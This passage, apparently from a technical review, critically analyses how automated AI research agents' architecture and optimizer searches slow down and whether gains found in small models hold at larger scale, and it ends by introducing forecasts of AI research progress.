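The same formula gives even independent draws a 50% chance of a new record when the number of trials doubles. So if someone changes the instructions after 100 trials and a new best appears within the next 100, the change may not have caused it.

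### Fitting a curve to the running best

People often fit one of three formulas to a running best and use it to predict where the search will end:

$$a-be^{-n/c},\qquad a-bn^{-c},\qquad a+b\ln n$$

The exponential curve describes a search that picks at random from a finite list of equally good improvements. Each equal-sized block of trials closes the same share of the remaining gap to *a*, so the curve soon levels off there. In the power law, each doubling of the number of trials closes the same share of the remaining gap. The best score from many independent draws typically follows this curve when scores have a hard upper limit. The logarithmic curve rises by the same amount with every doubling and has no ceiling. It appears when larger gains are exponentially rarer, as in the simple search-space model used earlier.

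These curves can look almost the same for a long time. Suppose a search has improved a score by 1.00% after 10 trials, 1.55% after 32 and 2.00% after 100.

| Curve | Trial 10 | Trial 32 | Trial 100 | Trial 1,000 | Trial 10,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.00 | 1.55 | 2.00 | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Power law | 1.00 | 1.55 | 2.00 | 2.70 | 3.18 | 4.3 |
| Logarithmic | 1.00 | 1.51 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | none |

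At trial 100, the exponential curve implies that the search is nearly finished, while the power law implies that it is less than halfway there. The two curves differ mainly in what they predict for trials that haven't been run, so the existing data can't show which is right. With a small exponent like Li's 0.11, a power law is also hard to distinguish from a logarithm, which has no ceiling, so the power law's fitted ceiling is unreliable.

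A close fit doesn't help to choose between the curves, as Li's shuffled trials showed. One reason is that most points on a running best repeat the previous one. It is better to fit each curve to the first half of the trials and check which one predicts the second half, preferably using the average of several separate searches. If the fitted ceiling keeps moving as trials are added, it isn't a useful estimate of where the search will end.

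### One agent's ten-week search

The most detailed public record of a search slowing down is Safdar and Saadeldin's *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026). They had one agent design an image classifier whose attention could compare only channels, the separate maps of features that the network computes from the picture. Attention in ordinary image transformers compares positions in the picture, so published recipes for them were of limited use.

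The agent tested about 100 hypotheses one at a time over ten weeks, using about 2,400 GPU-hours. It kept each change that beat the current best and reverted the others. It worked first on CIFAR-10, then on the harder CIFAR-100, and finally on ImageNet. Safdar and Saadeldin divide the first 42 hypotheses into stages of discovery, exploitation and saturation.

The table follows their list of trials. The "expected from luck" column gives the number of changes the agent would have accepted in each stage if none had any effect. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy.

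| Stage | Trials | Accepted | Expected from luck | Gain per accepted change | Gain per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 6 | 4 (67%) | 1.6 | 5.71 | 3.81 |
| Exploitation | 7 | 5 (71%) | 1.7 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Saturation | 29 | 6 (21%) | 3.0 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| After literature access | 21 | 8 (38%) | 2.7 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31 | 10 (32%) | 3.1 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet | 17 | 2 (12%) | 2.5 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

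The first slowdown was not visible in the acceptance rate, which rose slightly between discovery and exploitation while the average gain fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level.

Most of that fall comes from one change. To test its first hypothesis, the agent added a feedforward layer to each attention block, which raised accuracy from 69.67% to 91.08%, about 80% of the total gain on CIFAR-10. Excluding this change, the average gains in the three stages are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.17, a much gentler decline. Feedforward layers are a standard part of transformers, so the large gain mostly reflects a weak starting point. The agent also didn't have to write the layer, because an existing setting could switch it on.

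During saturation, the agent gained 0.68 points by turning off two methods that blend training pictures. The other five accepted changes gained 0.31 points in total, or 31 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Safdar and Saadeldin did not measure run-to-run noise, so we can't tell how many of the five were real improvements. On ImageNet, the agent accepted no more changes than luck would produce.

The CIFAR-100 record also shows why all trials need the same scoring conditions. An early trial scored 84.11%, while the stage's final program scored 83.37%, but the agent discarded the early trial, perhaps because it came from a longer training run. Including it in the running best would make the whole stage look flat.

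#### What happened when the search space widened

After 42 hypotheses, Safdar and Saadeldin gave the agent access to published papers and code, allowed it to change the program's code, and required it to cite a source for each idea or say the idea was its own. Code changes rose from 5% of proposals to 76%, but the gain per accepted change was 0.19 points, compared with 0.29 before the transition, excluding the first hypothesis.

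They conclude that an agent's long-run productivity depends most on what it is allowed to do. The gain per trial doubled from its level during saturation, which supports a weaker version of this claim. Percentage points understate the improvement, because fewer errors remained to fix by then. The average accepted change removed about 3% of the remaining errors during saturation and 4.4% afterwards.

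But with numbers this small, a difference as large as that between 6 of 29 and 8 of 21 would appear about a fifth of the time even if the true acceptance rate had stayed the same. Three things also changed at once, so we can't tell from the record whether the papers, the permission or the new instructions helped. The permission may not even have been new, because one of the paper's tables lists code editing among the agent's tools from the beginning.

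More than half of the later CIFAR-100 gains came from turning back on two settings that the agent had turned off for CIFAR-10, so the search recovered less than the gains suggest.

#### Timid agent or missing gains?

Safdar and Saadeldin think the keep-or-revert rule caused most of the agent's preference for small, safe changes. They argue that the rule amounts to hill climbing, so any agent that follows it will look greedy, whatever its own preferences. Their main evidence is that the proportion of code changes jumped while the model stayed the same.

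That evidence doesn't support the explanation, because every stage of the experiment used the same acceptance rule. The jump shows that permissions and instructions strongly affect what an agent proposes.

The rule also allows large steps. Hill climbing determines which changes are kept, and a large change that fails uses one trial, just as a small one does. The rule does explain why the agent never returned to an abandoned design, and why it couldn't build on two changes that each did harm alone but might have helped together.

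The alternative is that the easy gains were gone. The ImageNet stage comes closest to testing this, because its instructions required bold structural ideas and every proposal changed the code. If a bolder agent could have found large gains, some should have appeared, but the agent accepted two of 17 changes, for a total gain of 0.26 points. This isn't decisive, because the agent judged each design with little or no retuning, which can make a good design look bad. The keep-or-revert rule may therefore have done more harm by leading the agent to reject bold ideas than by discouraging it from proposing them.

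The agent did show some timidity of its own. After its second success on ImageNet, a more lightweight form of channel attention, it proposed five variations on that design in a row, and all five failed. During this time, it repeatedly wrote in its notes that it should switch to a fundamentally different kind of operation. After a bold idea failed, it usually made several cautious proposals, even when its instructions allowed another bold one.

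Depletion explains the shrinking gains better than timidity does, though timidity helps explain why the agent spent so many trials in areas that had stopped producing improvements. This evidence comes from a single run, and Safdar and Saadeldin present their division of the causes as a hypothesis. Testing it would take several agents working on the same problem with the same permissions, half using keep-or-revert and half developing several competing designs in parallel.

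### ASI-ARCH and the straight line

*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) makes a much more optimistic claim. Its system, ASI-ARCH, started from an existing design called DeltaNet and searched for new forms of linear attention, a more efficient kind of attention whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text.

1. The system wrote 1,773 designs and trained each as a 20-million-parameter model. This took about 10,000 GPU-hours, and 1,350 designs beat DeltaNet.
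2. It trained about 400 of these at 340 million parameters, for another 10,000 GPU-hours. Liu and colleagues counted 106 of them as state of the art.
3. They trained five of the best on 15 times as much text and compared them with leading human designs.

Liu and colleagues plotted the cumulative number of state-of-the-art designs against GPU-hours and got a straight line. They call this the first empirical scaling law for scientific discovery and conclude that more compute produces proportionally more breakthroughs.

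The study counted designs that passed a fixed bar, and that count can keep rising steadily while the best design hardly improves. If a constant share *p* of trials passes, the count after *n* trials is about *np*, a straight line, even if the last design is no better than the first. Independent draws from a fixed distribution would give the same line, but would produce a new best design only about eight times in 1,773 trials. Submitting small variations on one good design would make the line steeper.

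The initial threshold was also low, since 76% of designs passed it. The discoveries were not very diverse, and all five finalists use gates that mix several parallel paths through the network. At the small size, one of the 106 designs had a much higher loss than DeltaNet (5.15 against 4.57). A later version of the paper, retitled *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, leaves that design out and lists 105.

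The best result is a more useful measure than the count. The top finalist averaged 48.5% on a set of language tests, compared with 47.8% for Mamba2, the best human design in the comparison. That is a modest improvement for 20,000 GPU-hours, although some of that time went into confirming results at a larger size. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) reports a search by its best result. The search evaluated 63 candidates, chose one winner and retrained it at 1.3 billion parameters to compare it with human designs.

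The later version of the ASI-ARCH paper includes the best score so far at each point in shorter searches of 120 results each. The score is the sum of three parts, one of which is a language model's rating of the design.

| Results so far | Knowledge base chosen by people | Knowledge base chosen by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.352 | 2.353 |
| 40 | 2.352 | 2.353 |
| 60 | 2.352 | 2.451 |
| 80 | 2.352 | 2.550 |
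| 100 | 2.352 | 2.550 |
| 120 | 2.516 | 2.550 |

The search in the middle column did not improve for 80 trials, then made its largest gain in the table. If the trials were independent draws, a flat stretch from trial 20 to trial 100 would occur 20% of the time, so it was not strong evidence of a ceiling. Anyone who stopped at trial 100 would have concluded that the AI-chosen knowledge base was much better, but most of the difference was gone by trial 120.

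### Amazon's production searches

A stalled search wastes more time when each trial takes most of a day. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a twelve-week project at Amazon that applied Karpathy's loop to two parts of a book recommendation system. The project ran more than 220 trials, and the twelve weeks included some manual engineering.

The larger search trained a model that places similar books close together. The score, Recall@6, is how often a customer's next purchase was among the six books closest to one they had already bought. Each trial took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs. The team added to the system in stages.

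| Setup | Best Recall@6 |
|---|---|
| Engineers' own version, after four weeks of work | 3.79% |
| Agent that could change settings and architecture | 3.73% |
| Agent that could rewrite the training code | 4.17% |
| With a second agent to repair the code before each run | 5.48% |
| With a third agent to suggest new directions | 6.90% |

Each of the agent setups seemed to stop improving until the team made its next change. The third agent intervened only when the best score had risen by less than 8% over five trials. Its most useful suggestion was that the model's input was the problem and should describe which books people buy together. The score rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in the next three trials and later reached 6.90%.

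The five-trial trigger is a poor test of whether a search has stalled. After ten independent draws, there is a 67% chance that none of the next five will beat the best result so far. But the trigger can still be worth using, because a false alarm adds only a few sentences of advice, while each wasted trial uses hours of GPU time. Chandran and colleagues found that a three-trial window reacted to noise and an eight-trial window reacted too late.

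They argue that the added agents caused the gains, but acknowledge that accumulated trials may also have contributed. They had no comparison search that continued without the advice. The third agent also ran on Claude Opus 4.6, while the one writing the code used the smaller Sonnet 4.6, so the useful idea may have come from consulting a stronger model rather than from detecting a stall. The final figure of 6.90% is also flattering because it comes from the best of 11 evaluation dates, and the average was 6.18%.

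In the smaller search, the agent grouped books into a hierarchy, and each trial took 6 to 52 minutes. The agent raised the main score from 0.348 to 0.691 without help, then stalled. The score reached 0.735 only after a person told the agent to combine data on customers' behaviour with data on the books' content.

In more than 150 trials, this search never met all three of its quality targets at once. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the conflict between the targets is built into the problem. By a common rule of thumb, if none of *N* independent trials succeeds, the true success rate is probably below 3/*N*, here 2%. That bound applies only to the kinds of change this agent proposed, and its trials weren't independent. The team instead met the need by post-processing the model's results, which was outside the agent's search space.

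Some of the flat stretches came from wasted trials, which make a search look as if it has run out of ideas when it hasn't. In one run, 11 of 30 trials failed because the scoring program ran out of time. The agent also tested training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times, although its instructions said that this had already failed.

A single score can also hide progress. During an unrelated experiment, the larger search's agent found that 83% of the books had no position in the model and wrote a method to place them using their text. The system then covered almost six times as many books, but Recall@6 did not improve.

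### Exhausted space or stuck searcher?

A search can look stalled because the agent has stopped searching, which is worth checking before testing the search itself. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) found that agents tend to settle on the first idea that looks defensible. An outside program kept them from stopping, though in one case the agent still ended with the baseline as its answer. Changing the prompt to encourage ideas from other fields did not improve the best results.

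Four further tests each change one part of the search. Each test needs a control in which the original search continues for the same number of trials, because it might have found an improvement without the change.

| Test | If the score improves more than the control | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the same agent elsewhere, with its memory cleared | The first run was stuck | This agent tends to reach the same level, though another might go further |
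| Change the model, or use a tuner | The first searcher was the limit | The space may be nearly exhausted, or both searchers may miss the same ideas |
| Widen the search space | The added options contain gains that this agent can find | The added options may be useless, or the good ones too rare for the budget |
| Permit temporary losses | The acceptance rule was blocking progress | The rule probably wasn't the main obstacle |

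Restarting is the easiest test to interpret. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) reports that long-running research agents level off at substantially different scores and stay within what it calls idea basins, groups of closely related ideas. When runs in the same search space level off at different scores, the lower-scoring ones can't have reached the best score possible there. The paper's method copies the agent's work at some point and continues from there with the conversation history cleared, so the agent keeps its best program but loses the reasoning behind it. One restart isn't enough. If a quarter of starting points lead to a better score, one restart has a 25% chance of finding such a point, and five have a 76% chance of finding at least one.

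Changing the searcher gives clear evidence only when the new searcher makes progress, as Recursive's system did on the autoresearch task. If a second language model also fails, that is weaker evidence, because both models were probably trained on many of the same papers. A tuner is a useful second searcher because it doesn't depend on published ideas. If it improves the stalled program by changing only the settings, the agent had missed easy gains.

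An improvement after widening the search space is harder to interpret, because it doesn't show that the old space was exhausted. The agent might have improved just as much with a fresh start in the old space. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent and Amazon's both improved after gaining more freedom, but neither experiment kept a second agent working under the old limits. If it had, and only the agent with more freedom improved, that would show that the new options mattered.

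Letting a search temporarily keep changes that lower the score tests for improvements that need two changes at once. Suppose each change does harm alone, the two together help, and the agent proposes each with a 1% chance per trial, independently. Under keep-or-revert, both must appear in the same trial, which takes 10,000 trials on average. If the search can keep a losing version, it needs about 50 trials to find one change and another 100 to find the other. But the search has no way to distinguish the useful losing version from the useless ones, so it has to spend trials on many of them. The test should therefore set a limit in advance, such as 20 trials of retuning for each losing version, and judge only the final score.

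If all four tests fail, the assessor can estimate roughly how rare any remaining gains are. Suppose the tests use 300 trials in total, each with enough runs to detect a 0.5% gain reliably, and none finds one. By the 3/*N* rule, fewer than 1% of these searchers' trials would probably find a gain that large. Smaller gains could still exist, as could gains from ideas that none of the searchers would propose.

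## Testing whether small-scale gains hold at larger scale

Most automated searches train small models, but the largest savings would come from improving how developers train large ones. A change that reliably helps in five-minute runs may have no effect on a model a thousand times larger, or may make it worse.

### Why searches use proxies

Pre-training a large language model takes millions of GPU-hours, according to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026). The table converts training times into the number of five-minute runs on one GPU that would use the same computing time. The middle rows use training times from *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The last row assumes one million GPU-hours. The comparison is rough because chips differ in speed.

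| Training run | Chip-hours | Five-minute runs for the same time | Chip-hours for 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch trial | 0.083 | 1 | 58 |
| 1.2 billion parameters | 128 | 1,536 | 89,600 |
| 3 billion parameters | 1,152 | 13,824 | 806,400 |
| Large pre-training run | 1,000,000 | 12 million | 700 million |

Trying 700 changes on a 3-billion-parameter model would take nearly as much computing time as a large pre-training run. Even a single comparison at 1.2 billion parameters, with one run each of the old and new programs, takes more than four times as long as 700 five-minute trials.

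Besides proxy models, *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) describes proxy treatments, such as fine-tuning in place of pre-training, and proxy outcomes, such as validation loss in place of performance on real tasks. Autoresearch uses a small model and a very short training run, and it measures bits per byte. Any of these choices could give misleading results. Checking whether the results carry over to larger scales requires larger experiments.

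### How a gain can fail to transfer

The best value of a setting can change with model size. In experiments from *AutoLLMResearch*, by Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026), the best learning rate was 0.00195 for a model with 268 million parameters and 0.00069 for one with 429 million. Even a very precise search on a small model can therefore find the wrong learning rate for a larger one.

A gain can also shrink at larger scale. For example, an extra lookup table might help a small network that has too little capacity but add almost nothing to a large one. Another change may help only above a certain size, so a search on small models would wrongly reject it. The ranking of two helpful changes can also reverse between scales, which matters to a developer who can try only one of them at full size.

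### Comparing scaling curves

1. Train the old and new programs at three or more sizes, spread as widely as the budget allows.
2. Retune both programs at each size, with equal effort.
3. Fit a curve of loss against compute to each program.
4. Pick a loss, and divide the compute the old program needs to reach it by the compute the new one needs. Repeat this for lower losses.

The usual curve is

$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

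where *C* is compute, *E* is a floor that more compute can't get below, and *α* determines how quickly the loss falls. The ratio in step 4 is the *compute multiplier*. A multiplier of 1.11 means that the new program saves 10%.

Compute is a better unit than loss for measuring gains because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to about a 40% change in compute.

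If both curves have the same floor, the multiplier *m* follows a power law too:

$$m(C)=m(C_0)\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{\alpha_{\text{new}}/\alpha_{\text{old}}-1}$$

When the old and new programs have the same scaling exponent, the new one saves the same percentage at every size. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) contrasts this with a better exponent, which gives an advantage that grows with every doubling in size.

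In the next table, two new methods, A and B, each save 10% at the smallest size. The old program has an exponent of 0.0500 and a floor of zero. The exponent is 0.0494 for method A and 0.0506 for method B.

| Compute | Old loss | Loss with A | Saving with A | Loss with B | Saving with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.500 | 3.482 | 10% | 3.482 | 10% |
| 32 | 2.943 | 2.934 | 6% | 2.921 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 2.478 | 2.475 | 2% | 2.454 | 17% |

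A search at the smallest size can't distinguish A from B, however many seeds it uses. At 32 times the compute, their losses differ by 0.0125. One run of each is enough to detect that difference if the noise is as low as on the NanoGPT speedrun (0.0015), but it would take about seven runs of each with the higher noise of the 300-million-parameter setup described earlier. Confirming A's remaining 2% saving at the largest size would take about six runs of each program even at the speedrun's noise level, and each run would use 1,000 times the original compute. Beyond about 5,000 times the original compute, A would be worse than the old program.

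By the same arithmetic, a search can miss a gain. Suppose a third method has B's exponent but needs 5% more compute than the old program at the smallest size. Autoresearch would revert it after one trial, even though it matches the old program at 64 times the compute and saves 3% at 1,000 times.

Three sizes are the bare minimum. A curve whose floor is also fitted has three adjustable numbers, so it can usually pass through three points exactly, which leaves no data to check the fit. *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) used five sizes, from 70 million to 626 million parameters, to test a wider path for carrying information between layers. It fitted one shared floor to all six architectures it compared and estimated that the standard network needs 1.30 times as much compute to reach a loss of 3.00.

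*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) set the loss floor to zero because its range of compute was too narrow to estimate it. In its fit, AdamW needs 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach the same loss, with an interval of 1.49 to 1.63. The interval comes from refitting the curve to resampled points, so it would be just as narrow if AdamW had been badly tuned.

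### Whether better optimizers lose their advantage

Muon's large gain on the speedrun came from a small model, and researchers have long argued about how much of that kind of gain remains in larger models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The models were trained on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of text, a common rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter.

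Earlier papers claimed that new optimizers were faster than AdamW, some by a factor of two or more. One reason was that many of these papers ran AdamW with a learning rate from GPT-3's published recipe. On a 100-million-parameter model, tuning the learning rate alone makes AdamW up to twice as fast.

To make the comparison fair, Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned every optimizer one setting at a time, keeping a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no change did. They did this for six combinations of model size and training text. They then retuned only the settings whose best values had changed, on six more combinations, and fitted formulas to predict those values at 1.2 billion parameters. A full sweep for AdamW at that size lowered the loss by at most 0.003 compared with the predicted settings. They didn't report the same check for Muon.

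Muon's speedup over AdamW fell from as much as 1.4 times at the smallest model size to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. The fitted curves predict that at 7 billion parameters, Muon would end with a slightly higher loss than AdamW. Lion, the optimizer from the evolutionary search, was at most 5% slower than AdamW, but the gap widened with model size.

The ranking of optimizers also depended on training length. With eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, the optimizers Soap and Kron overtook Muon. Loss curves sometimes crossed late in training as the learning rate fell, so stopping a trial early could lead to choosing the wrong optimizer.

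Qiu and colleagues argue that the shrinking advantage came from poorly chosen settings for the larger models. They tuned each optimizer on a 190-million-parameter model and used scaling rules to set the learning rate and weight decay (the pull toward smaller weights) for models of other sizes. Muon, Soap and a related optimizer, Shampoo, then stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they kept the settings the same at every size, the advantage quickly disappeared. Halving or doubling the predicted settings on the larger models never gave a better result.

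The two experiments also used different batch sizes and amounts of text, so the scaling rules may not explain the whole disagreement. But later work supports the view that settings matter a great deal. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), ordinary Muon was again only about 10% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, while a version that controls the size of the weight matrices was 20% to 30% faster. At 8 billion parameters, that version beat AdamW by 0.04 in loss, although both optimizers used hand-chosen settings. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that another optimizer's advantage over AdamW shrank with scale when one of its settings was 0.75 but grew when it was 0.85. At 0.85, AdamW needed about 1.4 times as much compute.

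The prediction that Muon loses its advantage by 7 billion parameters therefore looks doubtful. Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 were trained with Muon, which also suggests that it works at scale, though we can't tell from this how AdamW would have done. An assessor who sees a gain shrink should retune at the largest size they can train before concluding that the method itself is the cause.

Fitting loss to compute alone can hide this kind of change. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) notes that such a fit doesn't separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of training text. In the 2025 comparison, Muon's advantage shrank with model size but often grew with more training text, and a single curve of loss against compute can't show both trends.

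### Scaling rules for settings

Qiu and colleagues' rules build on the Maximal Update Parametrization (muP), which specifies how settings should change as a network gets wider. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) used muP to tune a small model and transfer its settings to a large one without tuning the large one.

The learning-rate rule keeps each training step's effect on a layer's output constant as the layer gets wider. Each output sums contributions from *d* inputs. In one step, AdamW moves every weight by roughly the learning rate *η*, and these movements tend to reinforce each other, so the output changes by about *ηd*. The learning rate therefore has to shrink in proportion to 1/*d*, which means a layer four times as wide needs a quarter of the learning rate.

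Muon controls the size of the update to a whole weight matrix, so its learning rate shouldn't change with width for a layer with as many outputs as inputs. When Qiu and colleagues instead used AdamW's rule for changing the learning rate with width, Muon's advantage over AdamW at 1.4 billion parameters fell from about 1.4 times to less than 1.1 times.

The scaling rules assume that training length stays fixed as the network grows, but in practice people train larger models for longer. Qiu and colleagues found the rules close to optimal for an eightfold increase in width, but cite a larger study of Adam in which muP set the learning rate considerably too high. They also had to find a separate rule for weight decay by experiment. Each new optimizer needs its own derivation of the scaling rules. If an agent invents a learning rule in five-minute runs, someone has to work out how its settings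 should scale. Otherwise, a good invention may appear to lose its advantage in larger models.

### Settings that reverse direction

A setting can help in one experiment and hurt in another. In Safdar and Saadeldin's ten-week search, three choices the agent made on CIFAR-10 turned out to be wrong when it moved to CIFAR-100 and a larger model. The table shows how much switching on each method changed accuracy, in percentage points.

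| Method | CIFAR-10, 5.8M parameters | CIFAR-100, 22M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup (blends training pictures) | −0.68 | +0.77 |
| Label smoothing (discourages complete certainty) | −0.13 | +0.30 |
| Drop-path (randomly skips parts of the network) | −0.46 | +0.60 |

All three discourage memorising. The larger model can memorise more easily, and CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many pictures per class. Either change could explain the reversal, so it isn't clear evidence about the effect of model size. The label-smoothing result on CIFAR-10 amounts to only 13 test pictures and could easily be noise.

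The agent carried its old settings into the larger model and retested them only after the researchers told it to retune. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest recording the conditions under which each change was accepted and retesting the most important changes when those conditions no longer hold.

### Training an agent to extrapolate

Guo and colleagues tried to teach a language model to make such adjustments itself. They collected results from more than a million GPU-hours of experiments on four tasks: choosing an architecture, pre-training settings, reinforcement-learning settings, and the mixture of training data. Because the results were in a lookup table, the model could propose a configuration and see its score within seconds.

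They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on examples of successful reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward good proposals. During reinforcement learning, the model received results from very small experiments and had to configure somewhat larger ones. In the final test, it had at most five trials to configure the largest experiments, which used models of up to 7 billion parameters or up to 20 billion tokens of text.

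Regret is 0 for the best result that any method found and 1 for the worst. Training reduced the model's average regret from 0.247 to 0.035. Reusing the best settings from the smaller experiments did worse, which confirms that the best settings had changed.

This is good evidence that an agent can learn to choose settings for larger runs, but weaker evidence that it has learned general principles. In one case, the agent reasoned from the two learning rates quoted earlier that a 536-million-parameter model should use a value between them. That model is larger than the two models those rates came from, so the trend with size points to a value below both rates. The agent's choice of 0.00195 still worked better than the untrained model's 0.0055, possibly because the larger run also used ten times as much text. In the architecture task, the agent learned to avoid extremes and picked the middle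 of three widths, a rule that may depend on how the researchers chose the options.

Guo and colleagues estimate that their method would use 3.6 times less GPU time than starting from scratch on 30 tasks, but they extrapolated this from fewer tasks. All four tasks also have fixed lists of options, so the results don't show whether an agent could predict how newly written code would behave at scale.

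### Architecture changes in a shared setting

The classic test of whether published improvements hold up is *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, by Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021). They reimplemented more than 40 changes to the transformer in one codebase, with a 223-million-parameter baseline and the same settings throughout, and found that most didn't help.

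The modifications that helped were mostly small changes, such as a different activation function or simpler normalisation, or changes that added parameters or computing time. Several others that helped had been developed in the codebase used for the tests, which suggests that an improvement can depend on details of the surrounding code. The Evolved Transformer, found by evolutionary architecture search, was among the designs that generally did poorly.

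Errors in the reimplemented code are an unlikely explanation, since the inventors of six techniques checked and approved it. Fixed settings are a more serious concern, so Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer, which had reached a loss of 2.40 against the baseline's 2.18. According to Zhao and colleagues, 23 of them still fell short. But all the models were about the same size, so the experiment is better evidence about transfer between programs than between scales.

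Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes and added a second model size. At 1.2 billion parameters, six changes appeared to raise average accuracy on 12 tests, and two of those gains remained significant after correcting for the number of changes tested. They tried 12 of the changes at 3 billion parameters. HybridNorm, one of the two changes with significant gains, failed to finish training with any of three seeds, and training also became unstable with two other changes.

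Of the other nine, seven again scored above the baseline, by an average of 1.2 points at 3 billion parameters compared with 0.5 at 1.2 billion, and two were again harmful. The ranking of the seven was much less reliable, with first and sixth place swapping between the two sizes.

These larger gains at 3 billion parameters may be overstated, because all seven comparisons used the same baseline run. An unlucky baseline would inflate every gain. Even the smallest gain was more than four times the noise measured at 1.2 billion parameters, so luck probably doesn't explain why the changes beat the baseline. Both sizes also trained on the same amount of text, which left the larger model with far less text per parameter, and no change had its settings retuned.

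Their results also show a weakness of using loss as a proxy. Replacing the usual attention calculation with a sigmoid function raised validation loss by only 2.4% but lowered accuracy by 16 points. Autoresearch's score might worsen only slightly after such a change, despite the large drop in accuracy.

Attention Residuals, which let each layer adjust how much it uses from earlier layers, lowered performance by 6.1 points at 1.2 billion parameters and 6.7 at 3 billion. Yet *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a much larger model, uses them. The method may help only at large scale, but differences in implementation or settings seem at least as likely to explain the contrast, because the harm didn't shrink between the two smaller sizes.

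### Gains that grow with compute

The best evidence for gains that grow with scale comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). They compared modern transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that came before them, at sizes from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

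Most later improvements, by contrast, save about the same percentage of compute at every size tested. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four of the main changes made to transformers since 2017, the scaling curve shifted but its exponent barely changed. A constant percentage saving is the best case for a search that uses small models as proxies.

A second gain that grew with scale came from a change in configuration. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published early scaling laws that advised developers to spend most additional compute on larger models. The Chinchilla work in 2022 found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023 this change gave large training runs a 3.7-fold gain. Later researchers traced the earlier mistake partly to the small models in the original experiments, so even a careful scaling curve can mislead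 if its largest model is too small.

Their extrapolation has the same weakness, since it extends curves from models with at most 29 million parameters to the largest training runs of 2023. At that scale, they estimate that the improvements combined are worth a factor of 3,360. People also know much less about tuning LSTMs at different sizes, and better tuning could narrow the gap.

### Which kinds of change transfer best

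The evidence doesn't show that deeper changes generally transfer to larger scale worse than changes to settings do. The best numerical settings often change with model size, though scaling rules can predict some of that change. Most architecture changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested kept a roughly constant advantage as scale increased, and the advantage of moving to transformers grew. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the main danger for architecture changes may be unstable training, which may not appear in a small model. Changes to the learning rule seem to depend most on retuning, as Muon's history shows.

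Almost all of this evidence concerns changes that people invented and that were selected for publication. An agent that picks the best of 700 noisy trials may produce changes that suit the small model unusually well.

There is very little direct evidence on whether agents' discoveries hold at larger scale. The changes Karpathy's agent found also helped a model twice as deep, but he tested them only as a group. The training method that the weak-to-strong agents developed showed no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4. In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026), all 41 changes that an agent found in five-minute runs also worked in other domains, but the models had only about 8.6 million parameters and nobody tested the changes on larger ones.

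Companies that train large models probably have much better evidence on whether small-scale gains hold at larger scale. *ArchSpace* (2026), a public platform for recording architecture experiments, notes that these companies rarely publish which ideas they abandoned or why, and that academic researchers often test at a single small size.

A useful experiment would take 20 accepted changes of each kind, 60 in total, from one agent's search, retune each at three model sizes, and compare how the compute multipliers vary with size. Testing all 60 at 1.2 billion parameters, with one run each and no retuning, would take about 7,700 chip-hours. Retuning with ten runs per change would take about 77,000, which a large laboratory could provide but most academic groups could not.

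## From one search loop to a forecast of AI progress

When an improvement does hold at full size, a forecaster can express its value as time saved. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that pace, the 11% saving from Karpathy's first nanochat search would be worth

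$$\frac{\ln(2.02/1.80)}{\ln 3}\approx 0.105\text{ years}$$

or 38 days of ordinary progress, if it carried over to the largest models. A lab that makes this gain once is 38 days ahead, but its rate of progress is the same as before. The rate changes only if searches keep finding gains faster than people did. That depends on how much research an extra agent adds when the number of GPUs stays the same.

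### Research labour and experiment compute

Forecasters usually treat research as a production process with two inputs. *Research labour*, *L*, is the thinking and coding done by people and AI agents. *Experiment compute*, *K*, is the chip time spent on test runs. A standard formula combines them into *research output*, *R*:

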